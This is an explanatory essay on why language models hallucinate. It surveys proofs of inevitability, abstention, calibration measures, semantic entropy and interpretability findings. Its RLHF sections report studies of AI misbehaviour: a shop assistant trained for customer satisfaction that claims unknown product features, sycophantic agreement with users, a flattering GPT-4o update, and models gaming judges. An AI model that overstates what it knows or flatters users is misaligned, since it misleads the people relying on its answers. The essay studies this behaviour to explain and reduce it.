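*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply on a Springer Nature community site, objects to applying Frankfurt's moral category of bullshit to language models at all. But even if the category fits, a system that is indifferent to truth can still be reliable. A thermometer has no concern for the temperature, yet its readings follow it closely. Training that rewards correct answers could likewise make a model's output more accurate without giving the model any concern for truth. The term "bullshit" may fairly describe how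 the output arises, but it doesn't predict how often the output will be wrong.

### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) offers a mathematical proof that applies to any language model, not just to transformers. The proof treats a model as a program that takes in any text and eventually returns another text, and it assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer. Under the paper's definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

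The proof uses a method that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. The list can be infinite, as long as a program could generate it.
2. List all possible questions. Each is a finite string of characters, so they can go in order of length.
3. Draw a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, and fill in every answer.
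4. Go down the diagonal and choose the correct answers so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second model about the second question, and so on.

With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the table might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Model 3 | No | No | **No** |
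| Correct answer | No | No | Yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. Each one becomes wrong infinitely often if the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that number on the list. The correct answer to question 100, for example, differs from the answers of the first 100 models. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every question after it. This version needs questions with open-ended answers, because a yes-or-no question has no answer left once two models disagree.

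The proof still applies when a second model checks the first, because the two together make up a single program, which has its own row in some table. Xu and colleagues conclude that no language model can completely prevent its own hallucinations.

### What the proof leaves open

The correct answer to question 1 in the table is "no" only because model 1 answered "yes". The proof starts with the models and constructs a set of facts that makes each one wrong on some question, rather than testing them on facts about the world. It therefore shows that no model can be right under every possible set of facts, but it doesn't show how accurate a model is under the actual ones. For example, a program that stores the capitals of Europe gets all of them right.

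Every current model fails at some real tasks, such as listing all the strings of a given length that use only two letters. At length 30 there are more than a billion, and the number doubles with each extra letter. The running time of existing models grows too slowly with the length of the input to keep up. However, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computing power. Questions about birthdays and the meaning of PGGB are in this group, because stating a stored fact takes very little computation.

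Their main theorem also doesn't apply to a model that gets outside information about the truth, for example from a database. The construction in step 4 depends on changing the correct answers while the models' outputs stay the same. If the retrieved documents change along with the facts, the outputs can change too. This is encouraging for RAG only where the documents contain the answer.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) repeats the diagonal argument and adds others. One concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever finish running on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a model always answered "yes" or "no" and made only finitely many mistakes. A programmer could store the correct answers to those cases in a table and use the model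 for everything else. The combination would always be right, which Turing showed to be impossible, so any model that always answers must make infinitely many mistakes.

Another of their arguments concerns memory. A thousand unrelated yes-or-no facts can turn out in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different ways, but fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ programs fit into 900 bits. So for almost every way the facts could turn out, no program of that size gets them all right. This limit is closer to everyday experience than the halting problem, since a model of fixed size can't store every obscure date.

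Mohsin and colleagues conclude that hallucination is pervasive because models make infinitely many errors. Their proof that there are infinitely many contains a slip. It chooses which model to contradict on question k with the formula k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so it contradicts each model only once. The version by Xu and colleagues does establish infinitely many errors, but that doesn't imply that hallucination is pervasive.

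A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still give wrong answers extremely rarely. Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from number 21 onwards would give a wrong answer to only about one user in a million.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove this point formally in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Whatever the correct answers are, and however often people ask each question, some training method can bring the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, given enough correct training data. Their proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer it has seen and returns a blank for anything else.

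The amount of data required, however, grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues describe such a program only to show that when hallucination causes trouble in practice, the diagonal argument can't be the explanation and the fault must lie in the data or the algorithm. That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't show that anyone can obtain the data or run the algorithm.

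### Abstaining, and knowing when to

In OpenAI's post about their preprint, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. The preprint describes a simple system that never hallucinates, built from a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. Even in their earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to take its statistical bound as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

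The same reply answers the argument from the halting problem. A system could run the program for an hour, then answer "yes" if it finished and "I don't know" if it didn't. It would leave many questions unanswered but would never give a wrong answer. The proof by Mohsin and colleagues rules this out only because it requires a "yes" or "no" every time.

Xu and colleagues partly concede the point. Under their formal definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever it differs from the correct answer. Yet they write that a model which never answers never hallucinates, and they limit their conclusion to useful models that eventually answer something outside their training data. They prove that no model can always give the correct answer, which is weaker than proving that every model must state falsehoods.

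In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Bowen Xu agrees that the earlier paper was wrong to treat "I don't know" as an ordinary error. He also points out that real models read and write texts of limited length, so the number of possible questions is finite and a model could in theory train on all of them. He still thinks hallucination is inevitable, but for a different reason.

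A useful system has to generalise to answer questions whose answers it has not stored. If it has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, it should be able to work out 1 × 2 instead of replying "I don't know". But the patterns it has learned may not hold in new cases. In an example borrowed from Bertrand Russell, a turkey that is fed every day concludes that it will always be fed, until the day the farmer kills it. No amount of past data removes this risk, although more data can correct an error about something the system has already seen.

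This is a serious problem for the database example. That system can tell when to abstain because a lookup either finds the question or doesn't. A language model has no such list of questions, and much of its value comes from answering ones that nobody wrote down in advance. Bowen Xu argues that adding a second model to detect errors doesn't solve this, because the detector will also encounter cases unlike those it trained on.

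His argument rules out a perfect detector, but an imperfect one could still prevent many false answers. Kalai and colleagues add that recognising a gap in one's knowledge can be easier than filling it. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some must estimate its confidence on each one. A RAG system is usually more like the second model, because the passages it retrieves tend to be on the right topic and it has to determine whether they contain the answer.

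Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that nothing inside a language model can support that judgement. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found signs of factual accuracy in models' internal activity. They therefore disagree about whether a model's computation differs at all when it retrieves "Production Guild of Great Britain" from its training and when it makes up "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

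## Third explanation: people reward confident answers

According to the third explanation, a model may reply with the same confidence when it lacks an answer, even if its computation differs, because people rewarded confident replies during later training. Developers put most chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage after pretraining that makes the replies people prefer more likely. If people prefer replies that sound sure, the model will learn to sound sure whether or not it has the answer.

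Human approval can explain why a model leaves out the warning that its answer is a guess. Accuracy scoring can't, because it rewards guessing but not leaving out the warning. If a model is asked for the capital of Mauritania, an accuracy test gives the same mark to "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". A person who compares the two replies sees the warning in the second and may hold it against that reply.

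### From one person's choice to a habit

RLHF usually works like this:

1. People read two replies to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each reply a score, r. Under the commonly used Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so only the gap between the scores matters.
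3. Developers train the assistant to write replies that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

The first step doesn't require people to check the facts. Raters who are short of time may go by superficial features, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), and a forced choice hides a rater's uncertainty. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) estimated how much each kind of error lowered people's overall score for a reply, and found that factual errors lowered it comparatively little.

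The third step can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version in which training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the reply's reward, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose people who see a plain and a hedged version of the same answer choose the plain one 55 times out of 100. The gap in reward is then ln(55/45), or about 0.2. A model that originally hedged half of its answers would hedge 45% of them at β = 1, but only about 12% at β = 10.

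### Whether raters and reward models penalise doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this preference in four datasets used to train an open-source reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters were therefore biased against doubt, but they preferred plain statements to emphatic certainty.

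The same bias was much stronger in the reward model. When Zhou and colleagues tested it on questions about capital cities, plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and replies that expressed doubt scored −1.86.

Hedged replies are often worse, which could also explain the dataset counts. In a separate experiment in the same paper, nine models from 2023 answered multiple-choice questions correctly 53% of the time when they expressed certainty but only 32% when they expressed doubt. Even raters who cared only about accuracy would therefore have rejected hedged replies more often. To isolate the effect of wording, a test has to keep the answer the same.

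Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to existing replies. They took pairs of replies in which one was known to be better, and had models compare two copies of each reply, one with a high score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). The models they tested consistently favoured the copy with the high score, whether the reply was good or bad. When the worse reply in a pair had the high score and the better reply had the low one, the models picked the worse reply far more often than before the scores were added.

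Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that Zhou and colleagues had used and the one that led a standard ranking. The researchers began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" instead of adding a number. A good reward model that can do the task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and then a direct wrong one. All five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also made them 22.6% less accurate, on average, at picking it over a wrong one.

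This bias was fairly easy to remove. Fein and colleagues averaged each model's internal activity over hedged answers, subtracted the average over direct ones, and removed the part of the activity that lay along the resulting direction. Each model then scored a hedge higher when it had ranked the answers wrongly and a direct statement higher when it had ranked them correctly. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The researchers did not train an assistant with the repaired models, so it is still unknown how much its replies would change.

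Developers can also choose what to reward. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for producing preference data, includes a template for scoring replies on whether their confidence matches their correctness. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, instead deliberately penalizes hedging. Each hedge beyond an allowed number multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it to 61% of its original value. The aim is to stop models from gaming the judge by hedging everything. A caption that says an animal is "possibly a dog" is hard to mark wrong, so developers can have good reason to discourage hedging.

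### What approval does to the assistant

Leng and colleagues also compared assistants before and after preference training. On a set of common-sense questions, the trained versions gave confidence scores mostly near the top of a 0-to-10 scale, while the earlier versions used more of the scale.

Higher stated confidence did not always mean worse calibration, though. After ordinary RLHF, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy shrank in nine of twelve comparisons for Llama3-8B, one of the two models Leng and colleagues trained, although they say that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse. One reason is that the model became more accurate. On school maths problems with written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, and a model that always claims to be nearly certain becomes better calibrated when it is right more often. For Mistral-7B, answering without written reasoning,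 the gap grew on five of six datasets, but never by more than two percentage points.

A second version of the experiment gives clearer evidence. In ordinary RLHF the assistant rarely states a confidence score, so the reward model can rarely favour high ones. Leng and colleagues therefore added a request for a score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the calibration gap for Llama3-8B was 46 percentage points before RLHF, 55 after training with the ordinary reward model, and 40 after training with one corrected to give higher rewards to worse replies when they stated low confidence. The corrected reward model gave a smaller gap than the ordinary one on all six datasets when the assistant answered directly, and the assistant's score on a test of general conversation hardly changed. The two assistants differed only in the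 reward model used to train them, so the reward model's bias does pass to the assistant when the reward covers stated confidence.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested a situation much closer to RAG. An assistant in a simulated shop had a table of product features and helped a customer who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G. The table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the entry out. The assistant was Llama-3-8B, tested before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction, and another language model classified its claims.

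| What the table said about the feature | Claimed the product had it: before, after | Said it was unknown: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5%, 97.8% | 8.8%, 1.0% |
| Missing from the table | 20.9%, 84.5% | 62.3%, 9.7% |
| Absent | 11.8%, 67.9% | 26.3%, 6.3% |

When the entry was missing, the assistant usually said so before this training but rarely did afterwards. Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model treated as likely, using the probabilities it gave to answers to multiple-choice questions about the products. These estimates changed much less than the model's claims. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training made the model less likely to report what information it had, rather than confused about the products.

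This is the best evidence for the third explanation, because the assistant stops giving a correct "unknown" once it is rewarded for pleasing people. But the case is extreme. The model is small, and the reward was for satisfaction at the time of the conversation, before the customer could discover that the phone had no 5G. The customer also hopes to hear "yes" about the cheapest product, whereas an employee searching a company's contracts usually has no preferred answer.

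### Agreeing with someone and answering them

The shop assistant's behaviour resembles sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The usual explanation for sycophancy is also that people reward it with their approval. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views.

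Agreeing with someone is still different from answering their question. A model can agree with someone who asks "PGGB is the Post Graduate Guidance Bureau, isn't it?", because the question suggests a view. If they ask only "What does PGGB stand for?", they have expressed no view, so the answer "Perfect Guard Group Buy" can't be an attempt to agree with them. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as endorsing a false view that the prompt states or implies, and they exclude errors made without such a cue. Their mathematics applies to both kinds of error, since it covers any feature of a reply that the reward favours.

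Some requests fall between the two, because the wording of a question or a request for action can imply a view. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. When a model complies, the person gets both agreement with the request's premise and the answer they asked for.

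Fein and colleagues found that the two biases also behave differently inside reward models. They took questions that each reward model had ranked correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. Depending on the model, it then scored the reply that agreed with the user higher between 24% and 63% of the time. The method that removed the bias against hedging did not work for sycophancy, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. Fixing one bias could therefore leave the other in place, so an assistant that no longer gives in to mistaken users might still invent the meaning of initials.

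### Whether users would leave

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield made the commercial version of this argument in The Conversation in September 2025, responding to the preprint by Kalai and colleagues. He accepts that a confidence threshold would reduce hallucinations but objects that the product would not survive, a point made more strongly in the Live Science headline *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Users expect a confident answer to almost any question, and Xing argues that they would quickly give up on a system that said "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. The cautious system would also cost more to run, because working out whether an answer is safe to give takes more computation than guessing.

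If he is right, correcting the raters or the reward model would not remove the commercial reason to encourage guessing. Researchers could test his claim directly by giving similar users two versions of an assistant that decline to answer at different rates and measuring how many keep using each. The studies of raters only record which of two replies someone prefers when reading them, and the raters usually don't find out later that the confident one was wrong.

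Even at that moment, people disagree about refusals more than the argument implies. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined cases where annotators disagreed about which reply was better, and found that refusals were a common source of disagreement, including refusals made because the model was unable to help. If everyone disliked being turned down, annotators would agree on those cases.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is the nearest thing to evidence from real use, and it supports both sides. In April 2025 the company released an update that made the model excessively flattering. It attributed the change partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so users' approval can push a commercial assistant towards pleasing them. But users also complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. People had liked individual replies but disliked the assistant as a whole,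 and the same could be true of confident answers. However, the episode was about flattery, and an assistant that often declines to answer would annoy people for different reasons.

Xing's argument is also about consumer products, where a wrong answer does the user little harm or the user may never notice it. A film company that buys a tool to search its contracts bears the consequences if the tool invents a clause, so it has more reason to accept one that sometimes finds nothing, provided that most of the refusals are justified.

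### What approval cannot explain

Preference training changes how often a model gives each kind of reply, but in the idealised account it cannot create new kinds, because multiplying a probability of zero by any reward still gives zero. Raters can make invented answers more common only if the model already has some chance of giving them. The invented birthdays suggest that this chance comes from pretraining.

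The shop experiment fits this explanation. When the entry was missing, Llama-3-8B made a definite claim in one direction or the other 38% of the time before RLHF and 90% of the time afterwards. Approval therefore accounts for most of the final figure in that experiment, but not for the 38% that was there before RLHF.

Even the confident tone does not come entirely from RLHF. Leng and colleagues tested Llama3-8B after it had learned from example conversations but before it had learned from people's choices between replies. It got only 12% of the school maths problems right when it answered without written reasoning. Its calibration gap was 86 percentage points, so it must have claimed to be almost certain nearly every time.

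The effect of human approval is harder to separate from other causes in current models. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and let them abstain. They almost never abstained, even as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. The paper notes that RLHF can treat an abstention as unhelpful, and that the usual training with rewards for correct answers gives abstentions no advantage over errors. Either could produce this result, and both probably contribute.

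Instructions can weaken this habit, however. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, asked GPT-5 mini questions from PopQA, a set that emphasises little-known facts. Without further instructions, it answered 97% of them, and 53% of those answers were wrong. When the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 29%, and 22% of those answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answer rate fell less, from 99.9% to 70%. Defaults also vary between tests. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini declined most of the questions in SimpleQA.

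Zong and colleagues then made GPT-5 mini give its best guess on the questions it had declined. Declining had prevented 88% of the wrong answers the model would otherwise have given, and 53% of the right ones.

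## Can a model tell when it does not know?

According to the second explanation, a model cannot tell when it does not know. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that nothing inside a language model represents ignorance. Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise wrong answers works well only if Ackermann and Emanuilov are wrong. If a model's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, it could respond to a penalty only by answering everything or nothing.

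Most of the evidence since 2022 goes against Ackermann and Emanuilov on this point. But the signs of uncertainty that researchers have found in models are weaker and narrower than a builder would want, and the models' replies often don't reflect them.

### Measuring confidence

A system is calibrated if, for every level of confidence c, a share c of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct:

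P(correct | confidence = c) = c

Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers put answers with similar confidence into groups and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a system answers 100 questions with these results:

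| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, so the system's confidence is off by 14 percentage points on average. If a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold for answering is 75%. The system would then give the 60 answers in the top row and decline the rest, scoring 42 − 3 × 18 = −12, compared with zero for declining every question.

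A system can have a low ECE and still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. The system in the table got 64 of the 100 questions right, so if it had attached a confidence of 64% to every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but it would have had no way to choose which answers to withhold. AUROC, used earlier for retrieval scores, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The system's AUROC is 0.58, and always reporting 64% would give an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

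Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. If a system's "90%" answers have been right 70% of the time, the builder can treat 90% as 70%. This kind of conversion does not help when right and wrong answers get the same scores.

### The probability of the answer

The measure of confidence that takes the least extra computation is the probability a model assigns to its own answer, which the model calculates anyway. Researchers can use it only if the developer makes it available. Zong and colleagues, whose tests of GPT-5 mini appeared in the previous section, could not use it for that model or for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

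Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues studied these probabilities in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options across a wide range of subjects, and even on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included a few solved examples.

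The researchers then replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration became much worse, because even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Showing it 20 solved examples didn't help. Comparing several concrete answers is evidently easier for a model than judging that all of them are wrong. This is a bad sign for RAG, where "the documents do not say" is the equivalent of "none of the above".

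Those were mostly base models. GPT-4's calibration got worse after later training. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI measured calibration by comparing the model's probabilities for options A to D with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. The base model and the later version did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI tried, so the later training seems to have distorted the model's confidence without much changing what it could answer.

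Rewarding a model for correct answers can make it overconfident, even without raters who prefer confident replies. Suppose a base model answering a multiple-choice question gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%, and A is right on 70% of such questions. Pretraining favours those probabilities. A reward for choosing the right letter favours choosing A every time, so the model learns to give a probability of 100% to an answer that is right 70% of the time.

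*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a similar account and compares three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example conversations were both fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on choices between pairs of replies, using direct preference optimisation, was significantly miscalibrated. The paper attributes the difference to the training objectives. The first two versions were trained to minimise measures of error that are lowest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies, but the objective in preference optimisation does not have this property.

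The damage RLHF does to calibration may be mostly reversible. Kadavath and colleagues found that an assistant trained with RLHF looked very badly calibrated, but that changing its temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities, largely corrected this on three tests. They used a temperature of 2.5, which raises each probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales the results to add up to one, so 99% and 1% become 86% and 14%. The same temperature worked on all three tests, so RLHF had apparently exaggerated the model's confidence while leaving most of the information in it intact. The researchers warn that more intensive training could do harm that a change of temperature can't undo.

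How reliable a raw probability is also depends on the model. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

Outside multiple choice, the method has a more basic problem because a model splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". It can therefore give each wording a low probability even when their combined probability is close to 1.

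### Asking the model

A builder can also ask the model how sure it is. This works with any chatbot and adds only a line to the prompt. But the reply is also generated text, and its wording can depend on the prompt as much as on what the model has learned.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, had models answer real Google searches and state whether they were certain. GPT-4 said it was certain but gave a wrong answer on 36.7% of the questions. It was right more often when it claimed certainty, but still on only 55% of those questions, compared with 24% of the others.

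The same researchers changed these claims drastically with small additions to the prompt. Initially, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 expressed uncertainty about 17% of its answers. When the researchers added a warning that the model would be punished for being certain and wrong, the share rose to 69%. When they instead challenged each answer after the model gave it, the share rose to 97%, including nearly all the correct answers.

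Newer models still give confidence scores that don't match their accuracy. Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini for a confidence score with each answer on PopQA, the set of questions about little-known facts. The average gap between confidence and accuracy (ECE) was 0.17 overall and 0.20 for the 56% of answers with the highest scores. GPT-5 mini is a small model, so larger ones may do better.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested a more elaborate way of asking models how confident they are, using eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, and the 817 questions in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Each model listed the pieces of information it would need to answer a question, rated its confidence in each from 0 to 1, and answered only if the average reached a threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, the models declined about 12% of questions, and the share they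 answered wrongly fell from 13.1% to 8.9%. All eleven models improved, but the procedure takes three calls to the model instead of one.

About 31% of the models' abstentions avoided a wrong answer. Abstaining at random on the same number of questions would have done so about 13% of the time, so the ratings were informative. But the other 69% of the models' abstentions gave up a correct answer. The models also rated themselves highly nearly every time. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced the share of questions they answered by less than one percentage point, so very few average ratings fell between those values.

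Kadavath and colleagues showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model assigned to "true" as its confidence. This probability stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no solved examples, but it became fairly reliable with 20. On short answers, it improved further when the model could see several of its other attempts at the question.

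In that experiment, models of every size were also better at judging answers written by smaller models than at judging their own. Self-checking is hard because a model already gave its mistakes a fairly high probability when it wrote them, so it is likely to rate them as plausible again when it checks them.

### Comparing repeated answers

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when Kalai and his co-authors asked it three times for Kalai's birthday. A chatbot picks each token partly at random, so a guess tends to change from one attempt to the next, while a well-learned fact stays the same. A builder can measure this variation without seeing the model's probabilities or asking it to rate itself.

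The difficulty is that correct answers vary too, in their wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by comparing meanings. Entropy is a measure of how widely a set of probabilities is spread. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times at a temperature of 1, so that its answers vary as much as its probabilities imply. One more answer, at a temperature of 0.1, serves as the model's best attempt.
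2. Group the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer to "What is the capital of France?" A second language model, GPT-3.5, makes these judgements.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to one. If the probabilities aren't available, use the share of the ten answers that fall in each group.
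4. Calculate the semantic entropy, −Σ P(C) ln P(C), where P(C) is the total for group C. If the result is above a chosen cut-off, treat the model's best attempt as unreliable.

Using shares instead of probabilities, ten answers to "What does PGGB stand for?" could give any of these results:

| How the ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten mean the same | 0 |
| Nine and one | 0.33 |
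| Four, three, two and one | 1.28 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 |

If all ten answers named the Production Guild of Great Britain in different words, entropy based on exact wording would be 2.30, the same as for ten different made-up answers. Semantic entropy would be zero because the answers all mean the same thing.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology and school maths. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Semantic entropy is good enough to flag answers for checking, but a system that relied on it would still miss many errors.

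The method also worked on longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and the researchers extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, then collected three new answers to each question and measured how closely the answers agreed. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly, except that asking worked slightly better when the researchers discarded the most doubtful fifth of the claims.

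The main weakness of semantic entropy is that it detects only what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, errors that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. When asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, one model they tested sometimes gave the right variant and sometimes a different one. Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten answers were "Perfect Guard Group Buy", the entropy would be zero, as it would be for ten correct answers. Models repeat errors in this way when their training text contains a widespread mistake.

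Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree can also flag correct ones. One model said in some attempts that BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998 and in others that the launch was on 1 October 1998. The grouping step treated these as different answers and flagged a correct reply. Questions with many right answers raise a similar problem. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A model that chose numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time, but its answers would hardly ever agree.

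The researchers also removed the passages that came with some of the questions, because models that could read them made too few mistakes to study. The results therefore cover only answers from parametric memory, and confidence may behave differently when a model has documents to read.

Generating ten more answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them can take up to 45 comparisons, each in both directions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes this computational demand as high and proposes a statistical estimate that requires less. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated answers. It trains a weighted sum to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activity, and reports that this works across a variety of models and tasks. If a weighted sum can recover the uncertainty, the model's internal activity must already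 contain that information in a fairly accessible form.

### A signal inside the model

Kadavath and colleagues had already looked for such information. They gave a model 30 attempts at each of many trivia questions and recorded the share of correct answers for each question. They then added an output to the model and trained it to predict that share from the question alone. They called this output P(IK), for the probability that "I know".

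On new trivia questions, the predictions were very well calibrated. The researchers also tested the 52-billion-parameter model on other kinds of problems, first after training it on trivia alone and then after training it on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. The table shows the AUROC in each case.

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
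| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The model's training on trivia carried over to arithmetic but only weakly to most of the other tasks, on which it was often poorly calibrated too. On story completion it gave low scores to everything. Farquhar and colleagues found the same weakness in a simpler predictor, which read the model's final internal state and was less accurate on types of questions it had not trained on. A company whose employees ask about film contracts can't assume a predictor trained on trivia will work for them.

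P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general rather than what a particular model can answer. The researchers tested this with two models of similar ability that were trained on different text. Each model was only slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other model's, so general difficulty probably accounts for much of the result.

Ferrando et al. (2024) later looked for the mechanism in *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models*, using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into components with recognisable meanings. Some components responded to whether the model recognised a person or a film. The researchers could make the model refuse questions about things it did recognise by changing these components, so the components influence the reply.

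In 2025, Anthropic published a more detailed study on its research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, tracing how components of this kind, called features, strengthen and suppress one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. When the researchers asked it as a chat assistant which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of an athlete with that name.

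The difference came from a group of "can't answer" features. These are active by default whenever the text is formatted as a conversation with the assistant, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features associated with known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

To check this, the researchers activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty.

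The same mechanism can fail. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the known-answer features, which held back the refusal even though the model could not name one of his papers. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline to answer about him too.

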